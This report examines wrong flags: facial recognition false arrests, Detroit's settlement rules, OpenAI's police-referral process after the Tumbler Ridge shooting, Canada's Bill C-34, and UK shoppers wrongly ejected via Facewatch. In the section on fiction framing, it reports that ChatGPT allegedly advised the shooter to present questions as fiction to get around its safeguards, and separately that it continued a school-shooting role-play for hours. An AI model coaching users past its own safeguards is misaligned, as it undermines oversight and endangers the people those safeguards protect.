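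McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that Lipps spent nearly six months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee. In her lawsuit, she says the detective could have found those records himself.

Police often rely on the wrong evidence to confirm a match. In Jacksonville, Florida, software identified Jalil Richardson as an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) found that the only other investigative step identified was a photo line-up, which police showed to the witness and his brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody.

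A line-up after a face match is weak evidence, because the software picks people who look like the offender. The other photographs usually show people who resemble the person it picked, and they may look less like the offender than that person does. Yu and Wessler say this problem contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

Suppose a face match has a 50% chance of being right, and a witness picks the real offender from a line-up 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to 86%. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 60%. A detective who treats the second result like the first would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

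The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said in an earlier case that he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face match as the only grounds for an arrest. His office denied that facial recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's case. A rule that requires "more than a match" still allows an officer to count the line-up as the extra evidence.

### The Detroit rules

In 2024, Detroit agreed that its police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up identification. They also need independent and reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA. The agreement settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting in January 2020. It is an exhibit to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024).

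The department also limits searches to serious violent crimes and home invasions. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before it goes to the detective. Their report must warn that it "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". It must include the original image and list anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or an awkward angle.

The report must also give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If there are five others and the software suggested none of them, that is a reason to doubt the match. The warning text adds that every result will be false if the real suspect isn't in the database.

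Detectives must attach this report to any request for a warrant against the person. A judge can then read the warning in its original words instead of relying on a detective's summary. If prosecutors bring charges, the police must give them the forms too.

The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) describes the new rules for line-ups. Police need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a line-up, and they may not use the photograph that the software found. They must show the pictures one at a time and ask witnesses how confident they are, without telling them about the match. Two supervisors must approve any request for an arrest warrant.

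Detroit already had some safeguards before the settlement. After Williams's arrest, the department introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Metro Times reports that officers could use matches only as tips, but police still wrongly arrested two more people. By the ACLU's dates, only Porcha Woodruff's arrest, in 2023, came after Williams's. Even one such failure shows the weakness of adding reviewers who look at the same two faces but don't have to find out whether the person could have committed the crime.

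The ACLU's April 2026 list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. This is encouraging, but police there had made only three known wrongful arrests of this kind in about four years, so the lack of later cases could be chance. More cases may also emerge. The agreement required the department to audit its arrests and warrants based on face matches since 2017 and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

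Under these rules, police may take longer to arrest a dangerous person whom the software has correctly identified. But detectives can use the name from a correct match to look for phone records, fingerprints or an alibi. In Richardson's case, a call to his employer might have been enough. Indiana has written a similar protection into state law, according to Yu and Wessler. Detroit's agreement remains enforceable in federal court until June 2028.

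## Deciding when flagged online messages go to the police

When software flags a violent conversation with a chatbot, the company's reviewers must decide whether to tell the police about a person who may not have committed any crime. A detective who doubts a face match can phone an employer to check an alibi, but the reviewers have little to go on except the conversation. They can't see whether the user owns a gun, and someone writing a thriller may type much the same words as someone planning a murder.

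OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had to explain how it makes this decision since a school shooting in Canada in February 2026.

### From detection to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that starts with automated systems scanning what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding messages and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user has broken the rules.

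OpenAI bans users for serious violations. It closes their account, may close any others they have, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. They can appeal.

OpenAI decides separately whether to refer a case to the police. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates further and rates the risk against a set of criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

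When OpenAI bans a user, even for violence, it usually tells no one else. Some people therefore lose their accounts over messages that the company does not consider alarming enough to report.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's software flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The managers decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

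On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen other people were injured.

In a letter to Canadian ministers later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

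Victims and their families are suing OpenAI and dispute its account of the decision. They allege that its investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. According to Bond, they also claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and said the investigators and the legal department report to him. OpenAI could settle this point by releasing a written record of who rejected the recommendation and why, if it kept one.

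The investigators' alleged conclusion and the company's explanation could both be accurate, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the managers may have been right that no attack was imminent. Although imminence is a sensible test for sending officers to someone's home immediately, it is a poor test for deciding whether to tell anyone outside the company about the person, since an attacker may be easier to stop months before an attack than on the way to the school.

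Reporting the messages to the police might not have prevented the shooting, as Bruno (2026) cautions in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, an opinion article that favours regulation. To prevent it, the police would have had to find the user, take the messages seriously and have legal grounds to do something useful, such as removing any guns from the home.

### The looser criteria

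O'Leary told the ministers that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible". Reviewers can now refer a case if they think violence may be imminent, even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. She wrote that under the new protocol, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

A test that requires someone to mention the target, means and timing of an attack would miss many real plans. If people planning an attack had a 50% chance of mentioning each detail, independently of the others, only one in eight would mention all three, and seven in eight would mention at least one. Many novelists and angry teenagers would also mention at least one, so OpenAI can't refer everyone who mentions a weapon or a school.

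The new criteria rely on judgement instead. Reviewers can respond to a worrying pattern that doesn't fit a checklist, but two reviewers could read the same chat and reach different decisions. The test still includes the word "imminent". Since OpenAI says it would now refer an account whose owner attacked eight months later, its reviewers must be reading that word more loosely than before or giving it less weight.

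In her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI seems to have loosened at least some of its criteria before the attack. If it had then rechecked accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have found this one in time. Any organisation that lowers a threshold should recheck recent cases that fell just below the old one, particularly when a missed case could be fatal.

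### From dozens of referrals to hundreds

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, which summarises another Wall Street Journal report. Between July and September 2026, it made over 200 referrals (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate.

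The two figures may count different things, because the first comes from people familiar with the company's work and the second from the company itself. Better detection or more users could also explain some of the increase. But user growth alone is unlikely to explain a 27-fold rise, so OpenAI has probably become much more willing to call the police.

The figures don't show whether the additional referrals did any good. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and supported this with links to two news reports. Two cases out of more than 200 can't show how often referrals are correct, and counting successful referrals can't show how many dangerous users the reviewers missed.

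An invented example shows why the missing numbers matter. If 6 of 30 referrals a year used to concern real plans and 40 of 800 do now, precision would have fallen from 20% to 5%, but the police would hear about 34 more real plans a year. They would also receive 736 more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone, or about 22 for each additional real plan. Many people would accept that if each report led to a short conversation at the front door, but far fewer would if innocent people spent weeks in jail.

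OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but it has no count of referrals for violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to breaking referrals down by country or to publishing the number of bans.

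Other AI companies' referrals are even harder to assess. Waldvogel and De Vynck write in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that AI companies' reports to the FBI have led to prosecutions and at least one conviction.

### The Brazilian case

One of the two cases OpenAI cited was the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police say his conversations with ChatGPT over about two months pointed to a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and take his own life (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*). The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI adds that he looked for information about ricin, a deadly poison, and claimed to have offered 50,000 reais for the killing (*عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله... محادثة مع ChatGPT تكشف والد حاول قتل طفله*).

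OpenAI warned the FBI, which passed the warning to a cybercrime unit at Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the ministry passed it to the state police, according to a police account in Correio Braziliense (2026). Officers stopped the man as he left work. He admitted to the conversations but denied that he intended to kill his son.

The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. LBCI reports that he had not been charged, because Brazilian law does not usually punish someone for preparing a crime. Police had found a knotted rope and four bottles of suspicious substances in his home. The substances were still being tested. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense and fantasising.

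The referral is easy to defend because the messages went on for two months, concerned an identifiable child and included a claim that the man had tried to pay for the killing. Most of the harm to him came from what the authorities did next. The detention may have saved the boy's life if the police are right, but if the lawyer is right, the man lost almost two months of freedom over things he typed to a machine.

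OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Legal experts cited by LBCI reasonably objected that this removed the context. "Yes, let's do that" is much more worrying if the user proposed the killing than if the chatbot suggested it as the next scene of a story. A company that refers a user to the police should send the whole relevant exchange, just as Detroit's detectives must attach the original image to a face match.

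The second case OpenAI cited involved cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida. It appears to be the one described in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and boasted that he had bought three guns. He had sent her photographs of the weapons and kept calling and texting her. The harassment is much stronger ground for an arrest, because police could confirm it from the woman's phone without working out what he meant in the chat.

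The Florida case also shows that a referral can be slow. Waldvogel and De Vynck, citing a police affidavit, report that the user had repeatedly described his plans since March, and that the FBI notified local police in May. It isn't clear how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed the threats.

### Arguments inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff from several departments met to agree on when to contact the police, working through about 10 real cases. According to Mint, the investigators wanted to refer far more users than the company did, while the legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman's view. The company worried that too many referrals could do unintended harm, especially by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

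In one case, OpenAI referred a high-school student in Tennessee to the police because he or she seemed to be planning a school shooting. In another, a teenager in Texas asked ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of his school and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT reportedly continued the role-play for hours, and managers decided not to report him.

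| User | What the user wrote or sent | Did OpenAI tell the police? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in Tennessee | Apparent plans for a school shooting | Yes | Not reported |
| Teenager in Texas | Role-play of a shooting at his school, with a map and photos of himself holding a gun | No | No violence that employees know of |
| Tumbler Ridge shooter | Descriptions of gun violence over several days | No | Killed eight people |
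| Farmer in Brazil | Messages over two months about killing his son | Yes | 54 days in detention; denies guilt |
| Man in Florida | Plans to kill his former girlfriend, and a claim to have bought guns | Yes | Arrested, then released on bond |

Based on news reports, the Texas teenager's messages look at least as alarming as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's. The teenager had apparently identified a target and shown a gun, but he is not known to have hurt anyone. The outcomes of the two cases are therefore a poor guide to which decision was more reasonable. A company that judged its decisions only by their outcomes would conclude that it was right to stay silent about the teenager.

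Reviewers also can't rely on the label "fiction." The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Reviewers should take a fictional setting into account but give more weight to details from the user's real life, such as a map of their own school.

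Reviewing real cases together is a good way for colleagues to check whether they apply a rule consistently. As with face matching, this would work better if everyone wrote down their decision before the discussion.

### How low the threshold should be

The case for a low threshold starts with how much worse a school shooting is than a needless police visit. In the formula used earlier to compare thresholds, suppose that preventing a shooting is worth 1,000 points and a needless visit does 1 point of harm. If a visit would prevent one in ten planned attacks, acting on a correct flag is worth 100 points, so a referral is worthwhile when there is at least about a 1% chance that the user is planning an attack. If the police would instead jail the user for weeks, which would always prevent an attack but do 100 points of harm to a user who wasn't planning one, the chance would have to be at least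 about 9%.

The right threshold for a referral therefore depends on how the police are likely to respond, and an American company may know little about that when it reports someone in Brazil.

Police can also have information that the company lacks. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder. Her chats and that simulation would have been more worrying together than either was alone. After the shooting, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told reporters that the government needed to understand which conversations police are "currently blind to," 620 CKRM reported.

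Bruno argues, however, that a blanket rule to report disturbing messages would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If one in 100,000 of 500 million users wrote something disturbing each week, police would receive 5,000 reports a week and might overlook a serious one.

Users may also change what they write. Hannaford (2026), in a paper for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, predicts that people will avoid sensitive topics if they know a company may pass their chats to the authorities. This could make everyone less safe if people with violent thoughts stop mentioning them to a chatbot that might have directed them to help. The effect is plausible but hard to measure.

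People also disagree about who should decide when to report a message. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except those who profit from them. His objection applies whether a company stays silent to avoid bad publicity or reports too many people to avoid being sued. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the company keeps its threshold and results private.

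### Steps short of calling the police

OpenAI now has several responses that don't involve the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may temporarily suspend the person's account if this keeps happening. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence. In April, the company also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact whom it could notify when the user may need support.

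These steps do less harm than a police visit when the flag is wrong. A parent may also know things that reviewers at OpenAI would have trouble learning, for example that their son is writing a horror story, or that he has been talking about revenge and there is a gun in the house.

Telling the family can be dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school, and nobody knows whether a warning would have saved her mother or put her in danger sooner. A violent parent might also punish a child for the messages. Before contacting a relative, staff should check whether the user has written about hurting that person or being afraid of them.

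Clinicians could do more than they do now. OpenAI's experts help its staff assess difficult cases, but the company has not said that they talk to users. A clinician who talked to the user could ask whether they have a weapon or have a date in mind, though people may lie, and reaching users in many countries would be expensive. A local mental health crisis team could be a better first call than the police for someone who seems distressed and has no apparent target or weapon.

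A ban is the riskiest response to use by itself. It stops the user from using that account to help with a plan, but the company can no longer see what the user is thinking unless staff notice a new account. It also doesn't get the person any help. Whenever OpenAI bans someone for violence, a named employee should therefore have to decide whether to tell anyone else, and record the reason.

### Canadian law and the lawsuits

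Canada's federal government has proposed a digital safety law, Bill C-34, that covers chatbots as well as social media. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 1 December 2026, when Culture Minister Marc Miller said he was open to reasonable amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026).

The bill would require chatbot companies to interrupt certain crisis conversations and direct the user to human help. Hannaford reads it as allowing, but not requiring, companies to report these conversations to crisis services or the police. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for referring chats to the police. Hannaford's group wants Parliament to reject the bill, partly because it believes companies could comply only by monitoring private conversations on a large scale. OpenAI already monitors conversations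 this way, so the disclosure rule would mainly let outsiders see how OpenAI uses the results.

The bill is more specific about social media companies. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* quotes clauses that would make them disclose how many times they notified the police, which agencies they told and in what circumstances. The clauses cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, but do not mention imminence. A chatbot company that used this wording to decide when to contact the police might well have reported the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025.

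Some Canadians want to make reporting compulsory. Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, argues that the province could pass such a law in a single session, and notes that Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general, supports the idea. The law professor Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, objected to extending an earlier bill to chatbots. That bill exempted private messages, and a conversation with a chatbot is more like a private message than a public post. Geist also recalls critics of a 2021 proposal warning that compulsory reporting would encourage companies to report too much.

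That risk depends on the penalties. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article, cites fines of up to 3% of a company's global revenue. If a company can be fined that much for missing a threat but nothing for a needless report, it will refer people whom its staff consider harmless. A reporting law would also need a threshold, so the dispute over where to set it would move from OpenAI to Parliament rather than end. That would still be an improvement in one respect, because the public could read the rule.

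The lawsuits add to the pressure from the fines. Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and another 30 people who were at the school sued on 2 September. British Columbia's government filed its own case in California on 21 September. According to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026), the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, cut off some violent conversations automatically and accept independent audits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company wants the victims' cases heard in British Columbia instead. Lee wrote in July that no Canadian court had decided whether a technology company has a duty to warn in these circumstances.

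The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked for changes to the criminal law to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor, told CityNews that the existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough.

People a company wrongly reports are much less likely to sue, partly because they may never find out. Bill C-34 would forbid social media companies from mentioning a police report when they tell a user what they have done about a flagged post. Secrecy makes sense while officers are investigating a threat. But if it continues after they have ruled the threat out, the person cannot explain what they meant or ask the company and the police to correct their records.

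## Correcting a wrong flag and compensating the person

When staff wrongly eject a shopper, the shopper at least knows that something has gone wrong, unlike a chatbot user whom a company has secretly reported to the police. After a wrong flag, the organisation should tell the person what happened, save the evidence, correct the record everywhere it was shared, prevent a repeat, investigate any complaint and compensate the person. British shoppers have had problems with almost every one of these steps.

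### Saving the evidence

On 29 April 2025, staff at the B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on 9 April. The BBC's *Man 'branded a thief' after shop's facial recognition error* reports that he asked what he had taken and the staff couldn't tell him. The store's footage showed him paying £7 for seven packets of cat treats. Long said the footage had been three days from deletion, and that without it he could not have proved his innocence.

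B&M apologised, and Facewatch said it had deleted Long's data as soon as B&M reported the mistake. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, adds that Facewatch suspended the user who had submitted the entry. Suspending a user prevents new mistakes by that person but leaves any earlier ones on the watchlist, so a supplier should also check the user's other entries.

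A watchlist entry can outlast the footage it is based on. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), Facewatch's chief executive said in 2022 that the company kept repeat offenders' images for a year after their last offence. If a shop deletes its footage after a month, an innocent person could face the same accusation for another 11 months with no way to disprove it. Shops should keep the footage, including any from the till, for as long as the entry is active. If they can't, they should delete the entry when they delete the footage.

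Deleting a wrong entry immediately can also destroy evidence the person may later want, such as who reported them and which stores received alerts. It would be better to immediately stop the entry from triggering alerts but keep a locked copy until any complaint is over.

### Finding someone who will listen

Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old from Chester, had to leave a Home Bargains store in February 2026 because Facewatch's system wrongly linked him to a theft. He rang the number on the Facewatch poster and got a recording telling him to email, according to SmarterArticles. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that emailing didn't get him answers either. Facewatch confirmed the mistake only after he made a subject access request, a formal request for the data an organisation holds about someone.

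In *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*, Donaldson (2026) reports that Facewatch sent Clayton a photograph and accused him of hiding items in a bag and stealing them. He asked both Home Bargains and the police for the footage. Facewatch said it had acted promptly, told him he should not have been on its system and permanently deleted his details. Home Bargains declined to comment.

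Clayton's account and Facewatch's may both be true. Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft* quotes Facewatch's chief executive as saying that the company acted promptly in each case once people "contacted the Facewatch data protection team". But someone who has just been thrown out of a shop is unlikely to know this team exists. The retailer itself should take the complaint, because its staff made the accusation and it has the footage.

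Whoever investigates should not have been involved in the original entry. Donaldson reports that Facewatch's moderators look at footage and witness accounts before they list anyone, yet Long and Clayton were both put on the watchlist. A former security guard has claimed that shops listed innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). If that is true, the guard who made an entry cannot be relied on to review it.

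### When there is no false record

Sainsbury's staff mistook Warren Rajah for a man on Facewatch's watchlist. To find out whether he was on the list himself, Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport. "Why should I be proving I am innocent to them?" he asked, as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*. Facewatch replied that it had followed its usual process for confirming someone's identity. It said it deletes the documents afterwards, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error*.

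Facewatch needs a photograph to search its list of faces, and it needs identification because otherwise anyone could send in a neighbour's picture to find out whether the neighbour is a suspected thief. But Sainsbury's could have spared Rajah these requests by comparing its footage of him with the picture in the alert.

Facewatch told Rajah that he was not in its database and had not triggered any alerts. This was true, but it didn't explain why staff had picked him out. The rights to see, correct and delete data apply to what an organisation has recorded, and Facewatch had no false record of him. It is also unclear whether a mistake like this breaks data protection law.

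A customer ejected because of a wrong flag needs an explanation from the store. The store may also need to correct its own records, such as an incident log that describes the customer as a banned shoplifter. Managers should tell every shift about the mistake, or a guard who remembers the ejection may stop the customer again.

The store has little time to establish what happened. Facewatch keeps pictures of the faces it detects for up to seven days, according to TechRadar. After that, it may be impossible to show whose face triggered an alert. This is still in dispute in Matt Arnold's case. Stores should save these pictures whenever they eject someone, without waiting for a complaint.

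### Correcting every copy

Facewatch's watchlist is shared, so a single deletion should stop alerts in every shop that uses it. Copies of the person's information elsewhere are harder to find. For example, *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, the ICO's July 2026 guidance for small retailers, allows shops to put a suspect's picture on a staff-only notice and to warn partner stores nearby. Deleting the Facewatch entry would not remove that notice.

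Copies held by the police are even harder to correct. In October 2026, Facewatch began testing a service that combines incident reports, footage and witness statements into case files for the police. SmarterArticles reports that the company would not say which forces receive the files. A wrongly accused shopper therefore wouldn't know which force to ask for a correction.

Rite Aid reached a settlement in the US after allegations that its staff had wrongly accused customers. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required the company to delete the images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms derived from them. It also had to identify everyone else who had received the images, tell them to delete their copies and demand written confirmation. But the order exempted government bodies, so Rite Aid did not have to pursue copies held by the police. A supplier could close this gap by logging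 every recipient and notifying each one, including police forces, to stop acting on a wrong flag.

### Preventing the next false match

Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist is likely to trigger more than one false alert. Suppose the software flags an innocent woman on 60% of her visits because she looks like a listed thief, and staff believe half of those alerts. They would confront her on 30% of visits, so if she visits weekly, the chance of at least one confrontation in four weeks is 76%.

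Deleting her data would not help, because the entry that causes the alerts belongs to somebody else. New Zealand's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, considers this problem in its guidance on the country's biometrics code. The code took effect on 3 November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply, according to Russell McVeagh's *New biometrics code to come into effect in November 2025*. The guidance gives the example of a shopper who asks a store to delete them from its watchlist after staff told them to leave.

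If the store listed the wrong person, it must remove their biometric information completely. If the software confused the shopper with someone else, the store should consider adding a note about the false match to the listed person's entry, which staff would see with the next alert. If the watchlist photograph is poor, the store could also replace it or remove the entry. The regulator also suggests reviewing the threshold and how staff check alerts.

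In the example above, a note that led staff to reject nine in ten of the false alerts would cut the chance of another confrontation within four visits from 76% to 22%. The regulator also recommends notes for twins and siblings, which might have helped Shaun Thompson, whom police mistook for his brother. Another option is to store the innocent person's face so the software can ignore it, but that would require them to give a company their biometric data to be left alone.

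### What the rules require

The Rite Aid order applies to only one company, while the New Zealand and UK rules apply much more widely. The table compares what they require.

| | Rite Aid order | New Zealand | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are on a watchlist | Written notice, with the reason and how long the listing lasts | On request | On request |
| Telling people when staff act on a flag | Written notice before or during the action, with the time and place of the flag | No specific rule in the correction guidance | No specific rule in the ICO's guidance for small retailers |
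| Handling complaints | Acknowledgement within 7 days and a written result within 30 more | To the organisation first; people can also go to the Privacy Commissioner | To the retailer first, then to the ICO |

The order's biggest advantage is that customers don't have to ask. Its complaint procedure also covers staff errors, because the company must investigate both whether the flag was wrong and whether staff responded properly. However, the company only has to tell the customer in writing whether the flag was wrong and, in general terms, what it did about the complaint. It could truthfully tell someone like Rajah that its system had made no error, without admitting that its staff had. The order should require the written reply to include both findings.

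These terms have not had a real test with facial recognition, because Rite Aid's five-year ban is still in force.

The New Zealand Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code factsheet 5* explains that people can ask an organisation whether it holds biometric information about them and what type, and can ask to see it. The Office also gives an example of a worker whom a door system wrongly refuses. It says that one such error would not necessarily break the accuracy rule, but the company must have a way for the worker to challenge the error and must review its mistakes regularly, and the problem must not be systemic.

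The ICO's guidance for small retailers focuses more on preventing mistakes than on correcting them. It tells shops to use clear images, stick to known facts and remove alerts they no longer need. It also says that businesses sharing information should agree on who answers requests from the people concerned. But it doesn't set out what a shop should do for a customer it has wrongly accused.

The ICO has investigated Facewatch before and concluded that it had broken data protection rules, including those on fairness, how long it kept data and the rights of children. Shipton reports that the ICO imposed no penalty because Facewatch gave assurances and accepted its advice, but warned in 2023 that it might take action after further incidents. In February 2026, the ICO confirmed that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch about Long's case. This was more than nine months after staff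 ejected him, too late to save footage that was three days from deletion.

### How much to tell the person

Retailers have some good reasons to limit what they say. A violent person might go after the employee who reported them. A thief who knows which shops share their picture could steal somewhere else. And the watchlist photograph may show somebody else. The Rite Aid order lets the company skip a notice when safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevent it from giving one.

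But these reasons don't justify hiding the accusation itself. A thief already knows what they stole and when, so stating those details reveals almost nothing, but an innocent person needs them to reply. TechRadar describes how staff at a Budgens told a woman to leave, accusing her of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months. Because the accusation included a date, she could look for evidence that she had been somewhere else.

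A shop should tell the flagged person the date, place and alleged offence, but withhold the names of staff, other people's photographs and the system's settings. It can also say when the listing ends. A thief who waits for that date will have gone a year without stealing, which is what the shop wants. If the person seems violent, staff can keep their distance and let head office explain in writing.

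Telling people when they are added to the watchlist is harder, because a shop often has only a picture of a stranger. It could still write to anyone whose name and address it knows, and tell the others the first time staff act on an alert about them.

### Compensation

A voucher for the shop that humiliated someone is poor compensation, even if the amount is reasonable. B&M offered Long a £25 voucher, a third of the value of the goods he was accused of stealing, and he refused it. Sainsbury's offered Rajah a £75 voucher, but The Independent reports that he had "no interest" in shopping there any more.

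Some people have taken legal action. The 19-year-old whom Home Bargains staff threw out sued the shop and Facewatch, according to IBTimes UK. Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone” after facial recognition* (2025) describes a legal complaint by a 64-year-old woman whom Home Bargains falsely accused of stealing paracetamol worth less than £1. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Alvi Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police over his arrest.

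UK data protection law allows people to claim compensation for distress caused by a breach. But a court case is a lot of trouble over a brief encounter in a shop, and Rajah might struggle to prove a breach. The Rite Aid order didn't help customers get compensation either. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that the company did not have to pay a fine, and the complaint procedure does not require it to pay people staff wrongly accuse.

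A fixed payment would be simpler. Paying £5,000 (an invented figure) for each of the three mistaken challenges that Facewatch's chief executive acknowledged would cost £15,000, or 3p for each of the company's 500,000 alerts a year. Big Brother Watch said it had been in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people over the past year. If all 21 cases involved Facewatch, paying them would cost £105,000, or 21p per alert. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, since many people would never contact a campaign group. If mistakes are as rare as the company says, retailers can easily afford the payments, and if they aren't, the cost would give retailers a good reason to improve their checks.

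A large payment would also give a retailer a reason to deny its mistakes, so the person needs a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

### A model sequence

The complaint deadlines in the sequence below come from the Rite Aid order. The sequence is written for a shop that uses an outside supplier, as Facewatch's customers do.

| When | What should happen | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
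| When staff ask someone to leave | Give them a slip with the alleged offence, its date and place, a reference number and a phone number that a person answers | Store manager |
| The same day | Save the store's footage, including any from the till | Store manager |
| The same day | Save the alert and the face that triggered it | Supplier |
| When the person disputes the flag | Stop the entry from triggering alerts unless there is good evidence for it | Supplier |
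| Within 7 days of a complaint | Acknowledge it and name the person investigating | Retailer's head office |
| Within 30 more days | Decide whether the watchlist entry, the match and the staff's response were each correct, and send the findings | An investigator at head office who had no part in the case |
| As soon as the investigator finds an error | Correct or remove the entry, add a note if the person is a lookalike, and get confirmation from every shop and police force that received it | Supplier |
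| As soon as the investigator finds an error | Correct the store's own records and tell all its staff | Store manager |
| With the findings | Apologise and pay compensation | Retailer's head office |
| If the person disagrees | Review the data protection complaint | ICO |

The ICO can't settle every dispute about how staff behaved, so retailers would also need to fund an independent body to hear cases like Rajah's.

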